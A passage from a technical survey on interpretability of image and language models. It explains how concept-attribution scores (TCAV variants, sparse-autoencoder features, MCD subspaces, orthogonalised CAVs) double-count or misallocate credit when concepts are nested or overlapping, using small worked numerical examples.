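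The split into 2 and 7 depends on the order of removal. If the analyst erased the rest of the car before the wheels, the logit might fall by 8 and then by only 1, which also adds up to 9. Erasing the wheels first leaves something that looks much like a car standing in long grass, whereas erasing the rest first leaves wheels alone on the road, which is less realistic. This is a reason to prefer erasing the wheels first and to be cautious with Shapley values, which give both orders equal weight.

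A part can have a larger effect than its whole. If the bodywork looked more like a minivan than a cab, erasing it might raise the logit. Erasing the wheels could then lower the logit by 2 and erasing the whole car by only 1, so the rest of the car would contribute −1.

Erasing pixels can't separate a kind from its subkind. "Car", "vehicle" and "object" cover the same pixels, so all three would score 9 and their sum would be 27. The analyst has to replace the car instead. Suppose that swapping it for a lorry lowers the logit by 6, and that erasing the lorry lowers it by another 3. The presence of a vehicle then accounts for 3, and its being a car rather than a lorry accounts for 6. If the substitute were a minivan, the swap might lower the logit by only 4, which would leave 5 for "vehicle". The report should therefore name the substitute or average over several. The analyst can no longer choose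 the order of removal, because "vehicle" can't be removed before "car".

Subtracting scores works in the removal example because the larger edit includes the smaller one. When scores weight cells, the larger score may not include all of the smaller one. In the earlier two-location example for Visual-TCAV, "wheel" scored 0.361 and "car" scored 0.654, a difference of 0.293. But the first channel at the wheel's location had a weight of 1 for "wheel" and only 0.48 for "car", so the "car" score did not include the whole "wheel" score. Adding up only the weight that "car" has beyond "wheel" at each cell gives 0.449 for the rest of the car. Before subtracting nested scores, an analyst should check that the containing concept has at least as much weight at every cell.

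### Three ways to report nested concepts

The simplest solution is to list concepts from one level only. A list of "car" and "street" is enough to test whether a network relies on the cab or on the street behind it. To test whether it relies on a roof sign, the list should contain parts, such as "roof sign", "wheels" and "bodywork". The parts may still share channels or occur together, but none of them contains another.

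An analyst who needs both levels can report the parent's score and then the child's contribution. For the photograph above, the entry would be "car 9, of which wheels 2 and the rest 7". For kinds, the entry starts with the general kind and then gives what the specific one adds, as in "vehicle 3, car rather than lorry 6". Longer chains, such as animal, mammal, dog and husky, work the same way if each entry gives only what it adds to the one before.

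Researchers can also trace how part concepts in early layers feed whole concepts in later ones. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) represents a trained image classifier as a graph whose nodes are concepts at different layers. The method finds the concepts itself, starting at the last layer selected. It groups each image's activations into regions, then divides each region again using the activations of the layer before. Clustering similar regions from many images gives each layer's concepts. This procedure guarantees that regions in an early layer lie inside regions of a later one, so the nesting is not a discovery about the network.

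A version of TCAV computes the connections between concepts. To connect an early concept such as "wheel" to a later one such as "wheel on the road", it tests each image segment of the later concept. The test is whether a small step towards the early concept's CAV would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster. The weight of the connection is the share of segments for which it would.

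In the graph for "tow truck" in VGG16, an older image classifier, concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth layer feed into a "wheel on the road" concept in the ninth. Two concepts in the last convolutional layer strongly influence the class, one covering tow trucks and the other covering background regions such as road, trees, people or the car being towed. Across several networks and 50 classes, Kowal and colleagues found that the last layer usually had about two concepts, typically an object and its background. In a more detailed analysis of three networks, the number of concepts in a layer peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network. A list of parts may therefore suit a middle layer better than the last one.

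The graph shows which parts feed which wholes, but its weights are shares of image segments. Like TCAV scores, they are not portions of a logit, so such a graph cannot provide the values 2, 7 and 9 from the removal example.

Kowal and colleagues tested the weights by averaging them along all paths from a concept to the class and comparing this average with the sum of the class logits for the concept's image segments. The two were positively correlated. But a concept with more segments can have a larger sum, so the correlation may partly reflect how common a concept is.

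The graph is more useful for finding the source of an error. When one network labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues compared each region of the photograph with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. A single score for the whole vehicle would not have identified the hood. Building a graph for four layers took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a graph for all layers took 36 hours.

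### Broad and narrow kinds in the same channels

An image classifier learns about kinds that its training labels don't include. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) studied networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "husky" and "Persian cat". It took the broader kinds, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal", from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind.

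For each kind, the method marks the locations in a layer where the activations most affect the network's output for that kind. A linear classifier then learns to separate these locations from those of other kinds and from the background. The method estimates each channel's contribution to the classifier using a formula based on Shapley values. This divides the recognition of a concept among channels, unlike a concept attribution, which divides a prediction among concepts. The formula takes absolute values, so positive and negative contributions do not cancel and the results need not sum to the classifier's output.

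In a late convolutional layer of VGG19, channel 445 contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and was among the top ten for "canine". If the scores for these five concepts weight channels similarly, adding them would count much of the same evidence up to five times.

Concepts that aren't nested also shared channels. Channel 199 contributed to "mammal", "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to the wheels of cars. So shared channels don't show that one concept is a kind of another.

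Heatmaps can also make a subkind look like a part. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers for broad concepts tended to cover the whole object, while classifiers for narrow ones picked out distinctive features such as eyes and heads. The map for "husky" might then lie inside the map for "animal" like a wheel inside a car, even though a husky is a whole animal. Subtracting the "husky" score from the "animal" score would not give the contribution of the rest of the animal's body.

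To check that they had found the right channels, Wang and colleagues used only the highest-scoring ones to locate objects. For the broadest WordNet kind in their hierarchy, which includes animals, people and plants, they counted a location as correct if the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. With the top 10% of channels, accuracy was 64.7% in VGG16 and 59.7% in ResNet50. With the top 80%, it was 62.6% in VGG16 and 70.7% in ResNet50. Information about this kind is apparently concentrated in fewer channels in VGG16 than in ResNet50. But locating an object doesn't show that the network uses the same channels to choose its class.

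### Why a parent is perpendicular to what its child adds

Reporting a parent concept's score and then the amount its child adds has a geometric counterpart in language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its last layer produces a vector for the text so far, and the model also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector.

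Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" to the vector for the text make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of a mammal and a bird, or affecting causally separable concepts. If such a vector exists, every animal word has the same inner product with it, and every other word has an inner product of zero after a suitable shift of the token vectors. By this measure, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and the difference between the vectors of any two animal words is perpendicular to the animal vector.

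Park and colleagues prove that the same holds for a kind and its subkind. Write $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ for the two concept vectors, with the lengths that the theory assigns to them. Then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

For example, the vectors could be (2, 0) for "animal" and (2, 1) for "mammal". Their difference, (0, 1), is what "mammal" adds, and it is perpendicular to "animal". The two concept vectors are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.89.

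This matters for any score based on directions. Schrouff and colleagues' formula for the last layer multiplies the change in probability by the squared cosine between a CAV and the output direction. If the output direction is (1, 0), the squared cosines are 1 for "animal" and 0.8 for "mammal", so the two scores add up to 1.8 times the change. For "animal" and "mammal beyond animal", the squared cosines are 1 and 0, so the scores add up to the change itself.

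The theorem requires exact vectors for all the concepts involved, which Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce. They expect words to scatter around the predicted values. It concerns angles measured after whitening, a transformation that makes the token vectors vary equally in every direction. The theorem applies only to the last layer, and the method defines each concept by a set of single tokens.

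The result covers kinds but not parts because of how it defines a hierarchy. One concept is subordinate to another if all of its words are also words for the other. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because mammal words, such as "dog" and "tiger", are also animal words. "Wheel" and "tyre" are not words for cars, so the theorem does not imply that a "car" vector is perpendicular to the difference between "wheel" and "car".

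Park and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Gemma-2B, using 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and checked it on others. Words with the concept should score 1 and all others 0. The held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words.

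*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the perpendicular directions may have nothing to do with meaning. Its experiments found similar geometry for nonsense categories and for random, untrained token vectors. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose whitening makes three token vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ perpendicular, each with length 1. An invented parent concept covers all three, and an invented child covers only $a$. The parent's vector is their average, $(a + b + c)/3$. Its product with $a$ is 1/3, which is also its own squared length, so it is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, for which this relation fails, but the average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

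Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. With randomly chosen parents, the vectors were not perpendicular, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the result. With shuffled token vectors, they were still perpendicular, which confirms that including one set of words in another can be enough to produce the result. But when the researchers estimated parent and child from separate words, the geometry held only for the real token vectors. This is the best evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, and an analyst who uses the result should also estimate parent and child from separate words.

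A later paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), traces the geometry to how often words appear near each other in text. In both simple word vectors and language models, the directions of greatest variation separate broad kinds before narrow ones, even when the concept vectors are not exactly perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player".

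*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to recover the hierarchy from the model itself. It infers that one concept is a kind of another if the first strongly matches the second's attributes. Measured against WordNet, the inferred relations reached an F1 score of up to 77.1 out of 100 for animals. F1 combines the share of inferred relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. A list of nested pairs from such a method would still contain errors, so analysts should check it before subtracting any scores.

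All these results concern language models. The last layer of an image classifier computes its logits in a similar way, with a vector for each class instead of each token, so a similar relation might hold there between "dog" and "animal". It would not extend to a part and its whole, such as "wheel" and "car", and it might not hold in the convolutional layers where analysts usually build CAVs.

### When a specific feature takes over a general one

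Double counting makes the sum of the scores too large. Sparse autoencoders can instead produce a correct sum but divide it wrongly between a general concept and a specific one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature that seems to represent a concept stays inactive in some cases where the concept is present, because a more specific feature activates instead.

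Their main example is the word "short" and the concept "starts with S". An autoencoder could represent the word with two features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But it is trained both to reconstruct the activations accurately and to keep as few features active as possible. It can use one feature instead of two, with no loss of accuracy, by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature and switching off the general feature for that word.

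Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent concept and $f_2$ that of the child, perpendicular and of length 1. The child appears only with the parent, with probability $p_{11}$, and the parent appears alone with probability $p_{10}$. Let $\delta$ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. When both concepts are present, the parent's feature has an activation of $1 - \delta$, and the child's feature contributes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The total is $f_1 + f_2$ for any $\delta$, so the reconstruction is always perfect. The average activation, which training penalises, is

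$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

It falls as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. In their toy experiment, the parent was present in 25% of cases and the child in 5%, always with the parent. Absorption then lowers the average activation from 0.30 to 0.25. The trained autoencoder showed the predicted pattern, but when all the features occurred independently, it recovered them all correctly.

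To see the effect on concept scores, suppose that the parent's direction adds 3 to a logit and the child's adds 1:

| Absorption | Score of the parent's feature | Score of the child's feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\delta = 0$) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Full ($\delta = 1$) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The scores in every row add up to 4, so they are additive. A reader cannot tell from the sum that three quarters of the effect has moved from one concept to the other.

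Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, one feature identified words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept.

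The researchers then asked the model for the word's first letter and set one feature at a time to zero. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Removing the "short" feature lowered this difference far more than removing any other feature. After they deleted the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect, so it had been carrying the first-letter information.

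Their absorption rate measures how common such cases are. It takes the words whose first letter a linear classifier correctly detects from the activations, and gives the fraction for which every feature for that letter is inactive and another feature takes over. This other feature must have the largest effect on the answer, by a clear margin, and point at least slightly towards the letter's direction.

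Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in autoencoders with more features and in those that kept fewer features active at once. Changing these settings reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the general feature stays weakly active. The rate cannot be measured after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later position in the text.

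Absorption differs from splitting, in which a general feature divides into specific ones that are easy to recognise. One autoencoder, for example, had separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and with a small "l". An analyst who finds both can add their scores to get a score for "starts with L". With absorption, the missing part of the score may be spread over many features with names like "short", and the analyst can't tell from those names that the features belong to the general concept.

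Absorption can occur without strict nesting. In another toy experiment, the specific concept appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general feature's activation was 1.00 when its concept appeared alone but only 0.67 when both were present. Absorption could affect parts as well as kinds. Most photographs of cars show wheels, but wheels also appear on bicycles and carts, so "wheel" would be the general concept and "car" the specific one. An autoencoder trained on an image classifier might then have a "wheel" feature that is weak on cars, where an analyst would expect it to matter. Chanin and colleagues tested only language models, so this remains a prediction.

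An analyst can check for absorption by training a linear classifier for the general concept and looking for images or words where the classifier detects the concept but the concept's own feature is inactive. The analyst can then test whether the features that are active there have a component along the classifier's direction. In the table above, moving that component back to the parent would restore the scores of 3 and 1.

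Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025 and named after nested Russian dolls, are designed to prevent absorption during training. A small group of features must reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. General concepts appear more often, so they are the most useful for the smallest group to learn.

The proof above shows why this should help. If the parent's feature has to reconstruct $f_1 + f_2$ alone, it supplies $(1 - \delta) f_1$ and leaves a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$, so absorption now increases the error. If this error has a weight of 1 in training and the penalty on activation has a weight of $\lambda$, the best value of $\delta$ falls from 1 to $\lambda/2$, which is 0.05 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

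The same requirement can also move credit the other way. A single feature that must reconstruct both $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ has the smallest average error if it includes some of the child's direction. In the toy experiment, a fifth of the parent's appearances include the child, so the best direction is $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$. The feature labelled with the general concept would then receive part of the specific concept's score. These calculations apply to two concepts in an idealised autoencoder and do not show how large either effect is in a trained one.

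## Splitting the activations into concept parts

In the absorption example, the scores added up to 4 in every row because the autoencoder wrote the activations as a sum of parts and the logit was a weighted sum of the activations. Any method that meets these two conditions gives concept scores that add up exactly. But when concepts overlap, there are many ways to divide the activations among them, and requiring an exact sum does not determine which to use.

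### Why a linear output makes the sum exact

Many image classifiers end with the same two steps. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all locations, and then compute each class's logit as a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. Write $\phi$ for the list of averages, $w$ for the class's weights and $b$ for the constant, so the logit is $\phi \cdot w + b$. If an analyst writes $\phi$ as one part per concept plus a remainder $\phi^{\perp}$, the logit splits in the same way:

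$$\phi \cdot w = \phi^{\text{wheel}} \cdot w + \phi^{\text{car}} \cdot w + \phi^{\perp} \cdot w$$

The constant $b$ is the logit when every activation is zero, so the contributions sum to the logit minus $b$. The slope of the logit is the same everywhere, so we don't need to integrate along a path. Unlike in Visual-TCAV, the parts add up to the activations by construction, because the remainder contains whatever the concepts leave out.

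### Exact splits that disagree

Suppose a layer has only two channels. The direction for "wheel" is (1, 0) and the direction for "car" is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. A photograph has activations of (1.8, 0.6), the output weights for "cab" are (1, 1) and the constant is zero. The logit is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. (All these numbers are invented.)

The simplest method projects the activations onto each direction separately. Both projections have length 1.8. One unit of "wheel" adds 1 to the logit and one unit of "car" adds 1.4, so the scores are 1.8 for "wheel" and 2.52 for "car". They sum to 4.32, almost twice the logit, because each projection includes what the two directions share.

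A joint solution instead finds the amounts of "wheel" and "car" that together reproduce the activations. Here that is one unit of each, since (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.6). The scores are 1.0 for "wheel" and 1.4 for "car".

The analyst could also remove the directions one at a time. Removing "wheel" first takes away (1.8, 0) and leaves (0, 0.6) for "car". Removing "car" first takes away (1.44, 1.08) and leaves (0.36, −0.48) for "wheel", which lowers the logit slightly.

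| Way of splitting | "Wheel" | "Car" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projections | 1.80 | 2.52 | 4.32 |
| Joint solution | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| "Wheel" removed first | 1.80 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| "Car" removed first | −0.12 | 2.52 | 2.40 |

Three of these splits are exact, yet the score for "wheel" ranges from −0.12 to 1.80. We can't use the sum to choose among them, just as we couldn't use the total explained variance to decide which of two correlated concepts should get the shared part. If the two directions were perpendicular, all four rows would be the same.

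An exact score also depends on the list of concepts. With only "wheel" on the list, its score is 1.80 and the remainder is 0.60. Adding "car" and solving jointly lowers "wheel" to 1.00, even though the network and the photograph are unchanged. However, the total for all listed concepts is the same whether the analyst solves jointly or in sequence, as long as the remainder is perpendicular to every listed direction.

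### Concepts as subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) builds on the joint solution. It represents a concept as a subspace, which is a set of directions and all their combinations. A concept such as "wheel" could then include several patterns, for example a tyre seen from the side and from the front.

The method finds the concepts itself by grouping the activations at individual locations in a set of images. It uses sparse subspace clustering, which reconstructs each location's activations as closely as possible from those of a few other locations. Locations whose activations can be reconstructed from one another form a group, and the main directions of variation within the group define the concept's subspace. People then name the concept by looking at the images in which it is most active.

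For a new image, the method writes the activations as

$$\phi = \sum_{l=1}^{n+1} \sum_{i} \varphi_i^l\, c_i^l = \sum_{l=1}^{n+1} \phi^l$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts, the vectors $c_i^l$ span the subspace of concept $l$, and $\varphi_i^l$ is the amount of each. The last part, numbered $n+1$, is the remainder, and it is perpendicular to all the concepts. Multiplying by the output weights gives the contributions $r^l$:

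$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_{l=1}^{n+1} \phi^l \cdot w = \sum_{l=1}^{n+1} r^l$$

Averaging over locations is also linear, so applying the same formula before averaging gives a heatmap for each concept. The mean of the heatmap is the concept's contribution.

Vielhaben and colleagues show a photograph that a network classified as a police van. Judging by their most typical images, the five concepts were roughly "windows and livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tyres". The first two dominated the logit, and only the remainder, mainly background, counted against the class. The contributions sum exactly, but two of the concepts have overlapping names, so an exact sum does not guarantee that a reader can tell the concepts apart.

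The formula for the contributions holds only if every step after the chosen layer is linear. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU($p + q - 1$), where "wheel" supplies $p = 1$ and "car" supplies $q = 1$. The output is 1, but it would be 0 if either concept were missing, so no fixed weights turn $p$ and $q$ into contributions. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore compute contributions only at the last hidden layer. They expect the method to work approximately at earlier layers if a linear model approximates the rest of the network.

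The number of concepts found in a layer depends partly on the method used. Kowal and colleagues usually found only about two concepts in the last layer, an object and its background. In the last layer of ResNet50, however, MCD found concepts for the class "beach wagon" that Vielhaben and colleagues identify as car body, windows, car roof, wheels and street.

### Where nested concepts break the split

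The joint solution is unique only if the concepts are sufficiently independent. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces share a direction, and they report that this was always true in their experiments. If two subspaces did share directions, they would remove those directions from both and treat them as a separate concept.

This repair can leave a concept empty when one concept is part of another. If the subspace for "wheel" lies entirely inside the subspace for "car", their intersection is all of "wheel". Removing it leaves an empty "wheel" concept, a "car" concept without wheels, and a new concept that is the same as the original "wheel". The result matches the entry "car, of which wheels" that an analyst would write for nested concepts, but only if the analyst recognises that the new concept is "wheel".

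Checking the subspaces in pairs is also not enough, because the split is unique only if no concept is a combination of the others. Suppose the two-channel example also has a concept "bodywork" with the direction (0, 1). The direction for "car", (0.8, 0.6), is then a mixture of "wheel" and "bodywork", as one might expect of a whole and its parts. No two of the three directions coincide, but the activations (1.8, 0.6) can now be split in more than one way. They could be one unit of "wheel" and one of "car", with contributions of 1.0 and 1.4, or 1.8 units of "wheel" and 0.6 of "bodywork", with no "car".

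Subspaces estimated from data rarely intersect exactly. On average, MCD described a ResNet50v2 class with about five concepts of 44 dimensions each, which together take up only about 220 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. Near-intersections are a bigger problem in practice. If the direction for "car" were (0.98, 0.20), almost the same as "wheel", the joint solution would be −1.14 for "wheel" and 3.54 for "car". These contributions still sum to 2.40, but small errors in the directions would change each of them greatly. Large contributions of opposite sign from two similar concepts suggest that the joint solution has separated them too finely.

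### How much the listed concepts leave out

An exact sum is easy to achieve if the remainder can be any size, so a report should state how large it is. Vielhaben and colleagues measure it on the class's weights:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Here $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights perpendicular to every concept. If $\eta$ is 1, the class depends only on the listed concepts. With five concepts for "beach wagon", $\eta$ was 0.89 for ResNet50, 0.84 for Swin-T, a transformer, and 0.49 for ResNet50v2. ResNet50 and ResNet50v2 have the same architecture and differ only in training. Across the ten classes tested, $\eta$ was lower for ResNet50v2 with 30 concepts than for ResNet50 with 3.

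These values do not measure shares of a logit. Suppose the two-channel example has another channel, perpendicular to both "wheel" and "car", with an output weight of 1. Then $\eta$ is 2/3 for every photograph, but the remainder contributes nothing when the extra channel is inactive and half the logit when that channel's activation is 2.4 and the logit is 4.8. An analyst who explains a single prediction should report both $\eta$ and the remainder's contribution for that photograph, which the formula for $r^l$ gives.

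### Testing the split, and a cost of perpendicular concepts

Vielhaben and colleagues tested their concepts by erasing image regions and measuring how the network's accuracy fell. They assigned each location to its most active concept and erased regions by filling them in to look like their surroundings, starting with the concepts that contributed most. They compared MCD with two variants that force the concepts to be perpendicular. One uses principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. The other rotates MCD's own subspaces one at a time.

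Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with concepts from two simpler clustering methods. With the perpendicular variants, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. In a photograph of a golden retriever, MCD separated the dog's head from its fur, but these variants did not. Principal component analysis needed an average of 147 single directions to reach an $\eta$ of 0.5, while MCD needed an average of 4.8 subspaces.

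The two-channel example suggests why one concept gets most of the attribution. The rotating variant starts with the subspace that covers most of the class's weights. "Car" alone has an $\eta$ of 0.98 and "wheel" alone has 0.50, so the variant starts with "car" and assigns it whatever the two directions share. "Car" then scores 2.52 and "wheel" scores −0.12, which makes "wheel" look irrelevant.

The erasure test supports MCD's ranking of concepts more than its arithmetic. The test assigns each location to only one concept, so it can't check how MCD divides a location to which both "wheel" and "car" contribute.

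### What a perpendicular "beard" means

Perpendicular directions nevertheless have an obvious attraction, because their projections never count anything twice. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train a whole set of CAVs together and penalise any pair that is not perpendicular:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

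The first term measures how well each CAV fits its own labelled examples. In the second term, each row of $C$ is a CAV, so $CC^{\top}$ is the table of cosine similarities between CAVs. If all the CAVs were perpendicular, this table would equal $I$. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The number $\alpha$ sets its strength, and an extra weight can make it stricter for chosen pairs of CAVs.

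Erogullari and colleagues tested this on two datasets, using the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and ResNet18. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, some of which often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache". FunnyBirds contains synthetic birds, and the researchers gave 70% of the birds with a particular beak the same type of tail. After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were perpendicular or nearly so in every experiment.

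To check that the CAVs still matched their labels, the researchers measured AUROC, which is how often an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it. The average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its original value, but the change varied by concept. For VGG16 on CelebA, "pale skin" improved most, "black hair" hardly changed and "young" worsened most.

The results depend heavily on the penalty's strength, $\alpha$. When Erogullari and colleagues trained CAVs from random starting points, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave nearly perpendicular CAVs with a slightly higher AUROC than CAVs trained separately. Much larger values sharply reduced AUROC. At the extreme, the penalty would produce perpendicular directions unrelated to their labels.

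Adding the ordinary CAV for "necktie" inside an image generator also gave some faces a moustache or glasses, while the perpendicular CAV added the tie with less effect on other features. In another test, the researchers taught VGG16 a shortcut by adding a timestamp to 40% of photographs of blonde people and 0.5% of the others. A white box often accompanied the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary CAV for "timestamp" lowered accuracy on clean images, while subtracting the perpendicular one preserved accuracy and made the network less sensitive to timestamps.

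A perpendicular direction is a worse explanation of the original word. A full beard usually includes a moustache, so a "beard" direction perpendicular to "moustache" leaves out part of what most people would call a beard. It is closer to "beard beyond moustache, necktie and the other attributes on the list", and it changes when the list does. In CelebA, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also have similar CAVs, and it is hard to say what a smile is without raised cheeks or an open mouth. For a kind and its subkind, perpendicular directions would contradict the geometry that Park and colleagues derived, in which "animal" is perpendicular to what "mammal" adds but not to "mammal" itself.

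Even then, the separation is incomplete. Turning "wheel" and "car" away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and the scores become 0.6 and 1.8, another exact split. The original "car" direction's projection on the new "wheel" direction is 0.45, down from 0.8, so photographs of cars would still register as partly "wheel". To remove that response completely, the "wheel" direction would have to be (0.6, −0.8), whose cosine with the original "wheel" is only 0.6.

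Erogullari and colleagues do not use their CAVs to split a logit into concept parts. In VGG16, several non-linear layers follow the one they studied, so the projections would not add up exactly to the logit even if the CAVs were perfectly perpendicular.

### When concept vectors add up

The joint solution has a clear interpretation if the network combines concepts by addition. In the two-channel example, the activations equal the vector for "wheel" plus the vector for "car". If the network represents a car with visible wheels as this sum, the joint solution recovers the right amounts, one of each, and the sequential solutions do not.

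Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, examine when this holds. They call concept vectors compositional if the vector $R$ for a combination is a weighted sum of the separate vectors, with positive weights:

$$R(\text{red sphere}) = w_1\, R(\text{red}) + w_2\, R(\text{sphere})$$

They used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and averaged its activations over all images of red objects to get the vector for "red". The images came from CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple objects, with three colours and three shapes. After centring the data, they found that the colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to the shape vectors. The colour vectors were not perpendicular to each other, and colours also cannot be combined, because an object that is entirely red cannot also be blue.

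If concept vectors add up, the scores for "red" and "sphere" should be enough to recognise a red sphere. Stein and colleagues trained a linear model to recognise such combinations from the concept scores and measured its average precision, where 1 is perfect. It reached 1.00 for the synthetic objects in CLEVR, but only 0.81 for photographs of birds labelled by colour and size. It reached 0.63 for the language model Llama 2, using statements labelled by topic and truth.

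Their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction, builds this pattern in. It finds a subspace in which the data form clear clusters, for example by colour, then removes that subspace and searches the rest. Concepts from different subspaces are perpendicular, but concepts within one subspace need not be. Its vectors were closer than any competing method's to the averages for labelled concepts, with cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.77 and 0.80 on the three datasets. But in the test of recognising combinations, at least one older method did slightly better on the birds and on the statements.

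A proof in the paper supports the same pattern, but it assumes that the vectors for combinations are random draws from a normal distribution, which may not hold in a trained network. Stein and colleagues also assume a flat structure and leave hierarchies to future work. Their definition excludes pairs in which one concept is a kind of the other, such as "car" and "vehicle". Anything that is both a car and a vehicle is a car, so the vector for the combination is the vector for "car". Unless the "car" and "vehicle" vectors are parallel, the weight on "vehicle" would have to be zero, but the definition requires it to be positive.

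The case where one concept is part of another, as a wheel is part of a car, is less clear-cut, but an analyst can test it directly by comparing average activations for loose wheels, cars with their wheels hidden and cars with visible wheels. If the average for cars with visible wheels is close to a weighted sum of the other two, the joint solution has some support. If it isn't, the network represents the combination as more than its components, and the joint solution will assign the difference to one of the concepts or to the remainder.

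### Splitting the class weights instead

An analyst can also leave the activations whole and split the output weights. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method from 2018, does this for concepts that people have labelled. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), it trains a linear classifier for each concept on the layer just before the logits, much as one would build a CAV. It then writes the weights of a class as a combination of the concept vectors $u_k$ plus a remainder $\rho$:

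$$w = \sum_k \alpha_k\, u_k + \rho, \qquad \phi \cdot w = \sum_k \alpha_k\, (u_k \cdot \phi) + \rho \cdot \phi$$

The people who supply the labels decide which concepts can appear. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* describes a greedy algorithm that then selects the concepts for each class and sets their coefficients. The remainder is the part of the weights that the selected concepts can't reproduce, so its size depends on the class and the available labels. Its contribution to a logit, $\rho \cdot \phi$, also varies between photographs.

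This sum is exact too, but the individual contributions can differ from those given by a split of the activations. In the two-channel example, the weights (1, 1) equal 5/3 of the "car" vector minus 1/3 of the "wheel" vector. The activations project to 1.8 on both vectors, so "car" contributes 3.0 and "wheel" contributes −0.6, whereas the joint solution for the activations gave contributions of 1.4 and 1.0. The "wheel" contribution is negative here because 5/3 of "car" puts too much weight on the first channel, and subtracting some of the "wheel" vector corrects it.

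MCD measures how much of each concept the photograph contains and multiplies that by the class's weights. Interpretable Basis Decomposition measures how much of each concept the class's weights contain and multiplies that by how well the photograph matches the concept. The two methods give the same score when the list has only one concept, but their scores can differ when it has several that are not perpendicular. In that case, readers can't tell which split a report used if it states only that "contributions sum to the logit".

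### Earlier layers, channels and relevant subspaces

To work in earlier layers, a method must first make the rest of the network additive. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Elisha and colleagues used for their cell attributions, does this while aiming to keep the total attribution the same at every layer. Concept Relevance Propagation builds on it and treats individual channels as concepts. Each cell belongs to exactly one channel, so summing the channels' attributions counts no cell twice.

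Here the network's architecture determines the list of concepts, and people can only name what they find. The arithmetic leaves no remainder, apart from anything lost in the propagation. In practice, though, some of the attribution remains unexplained, because some channels can't be named and others have meanings beyond the one they are named for, such as the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

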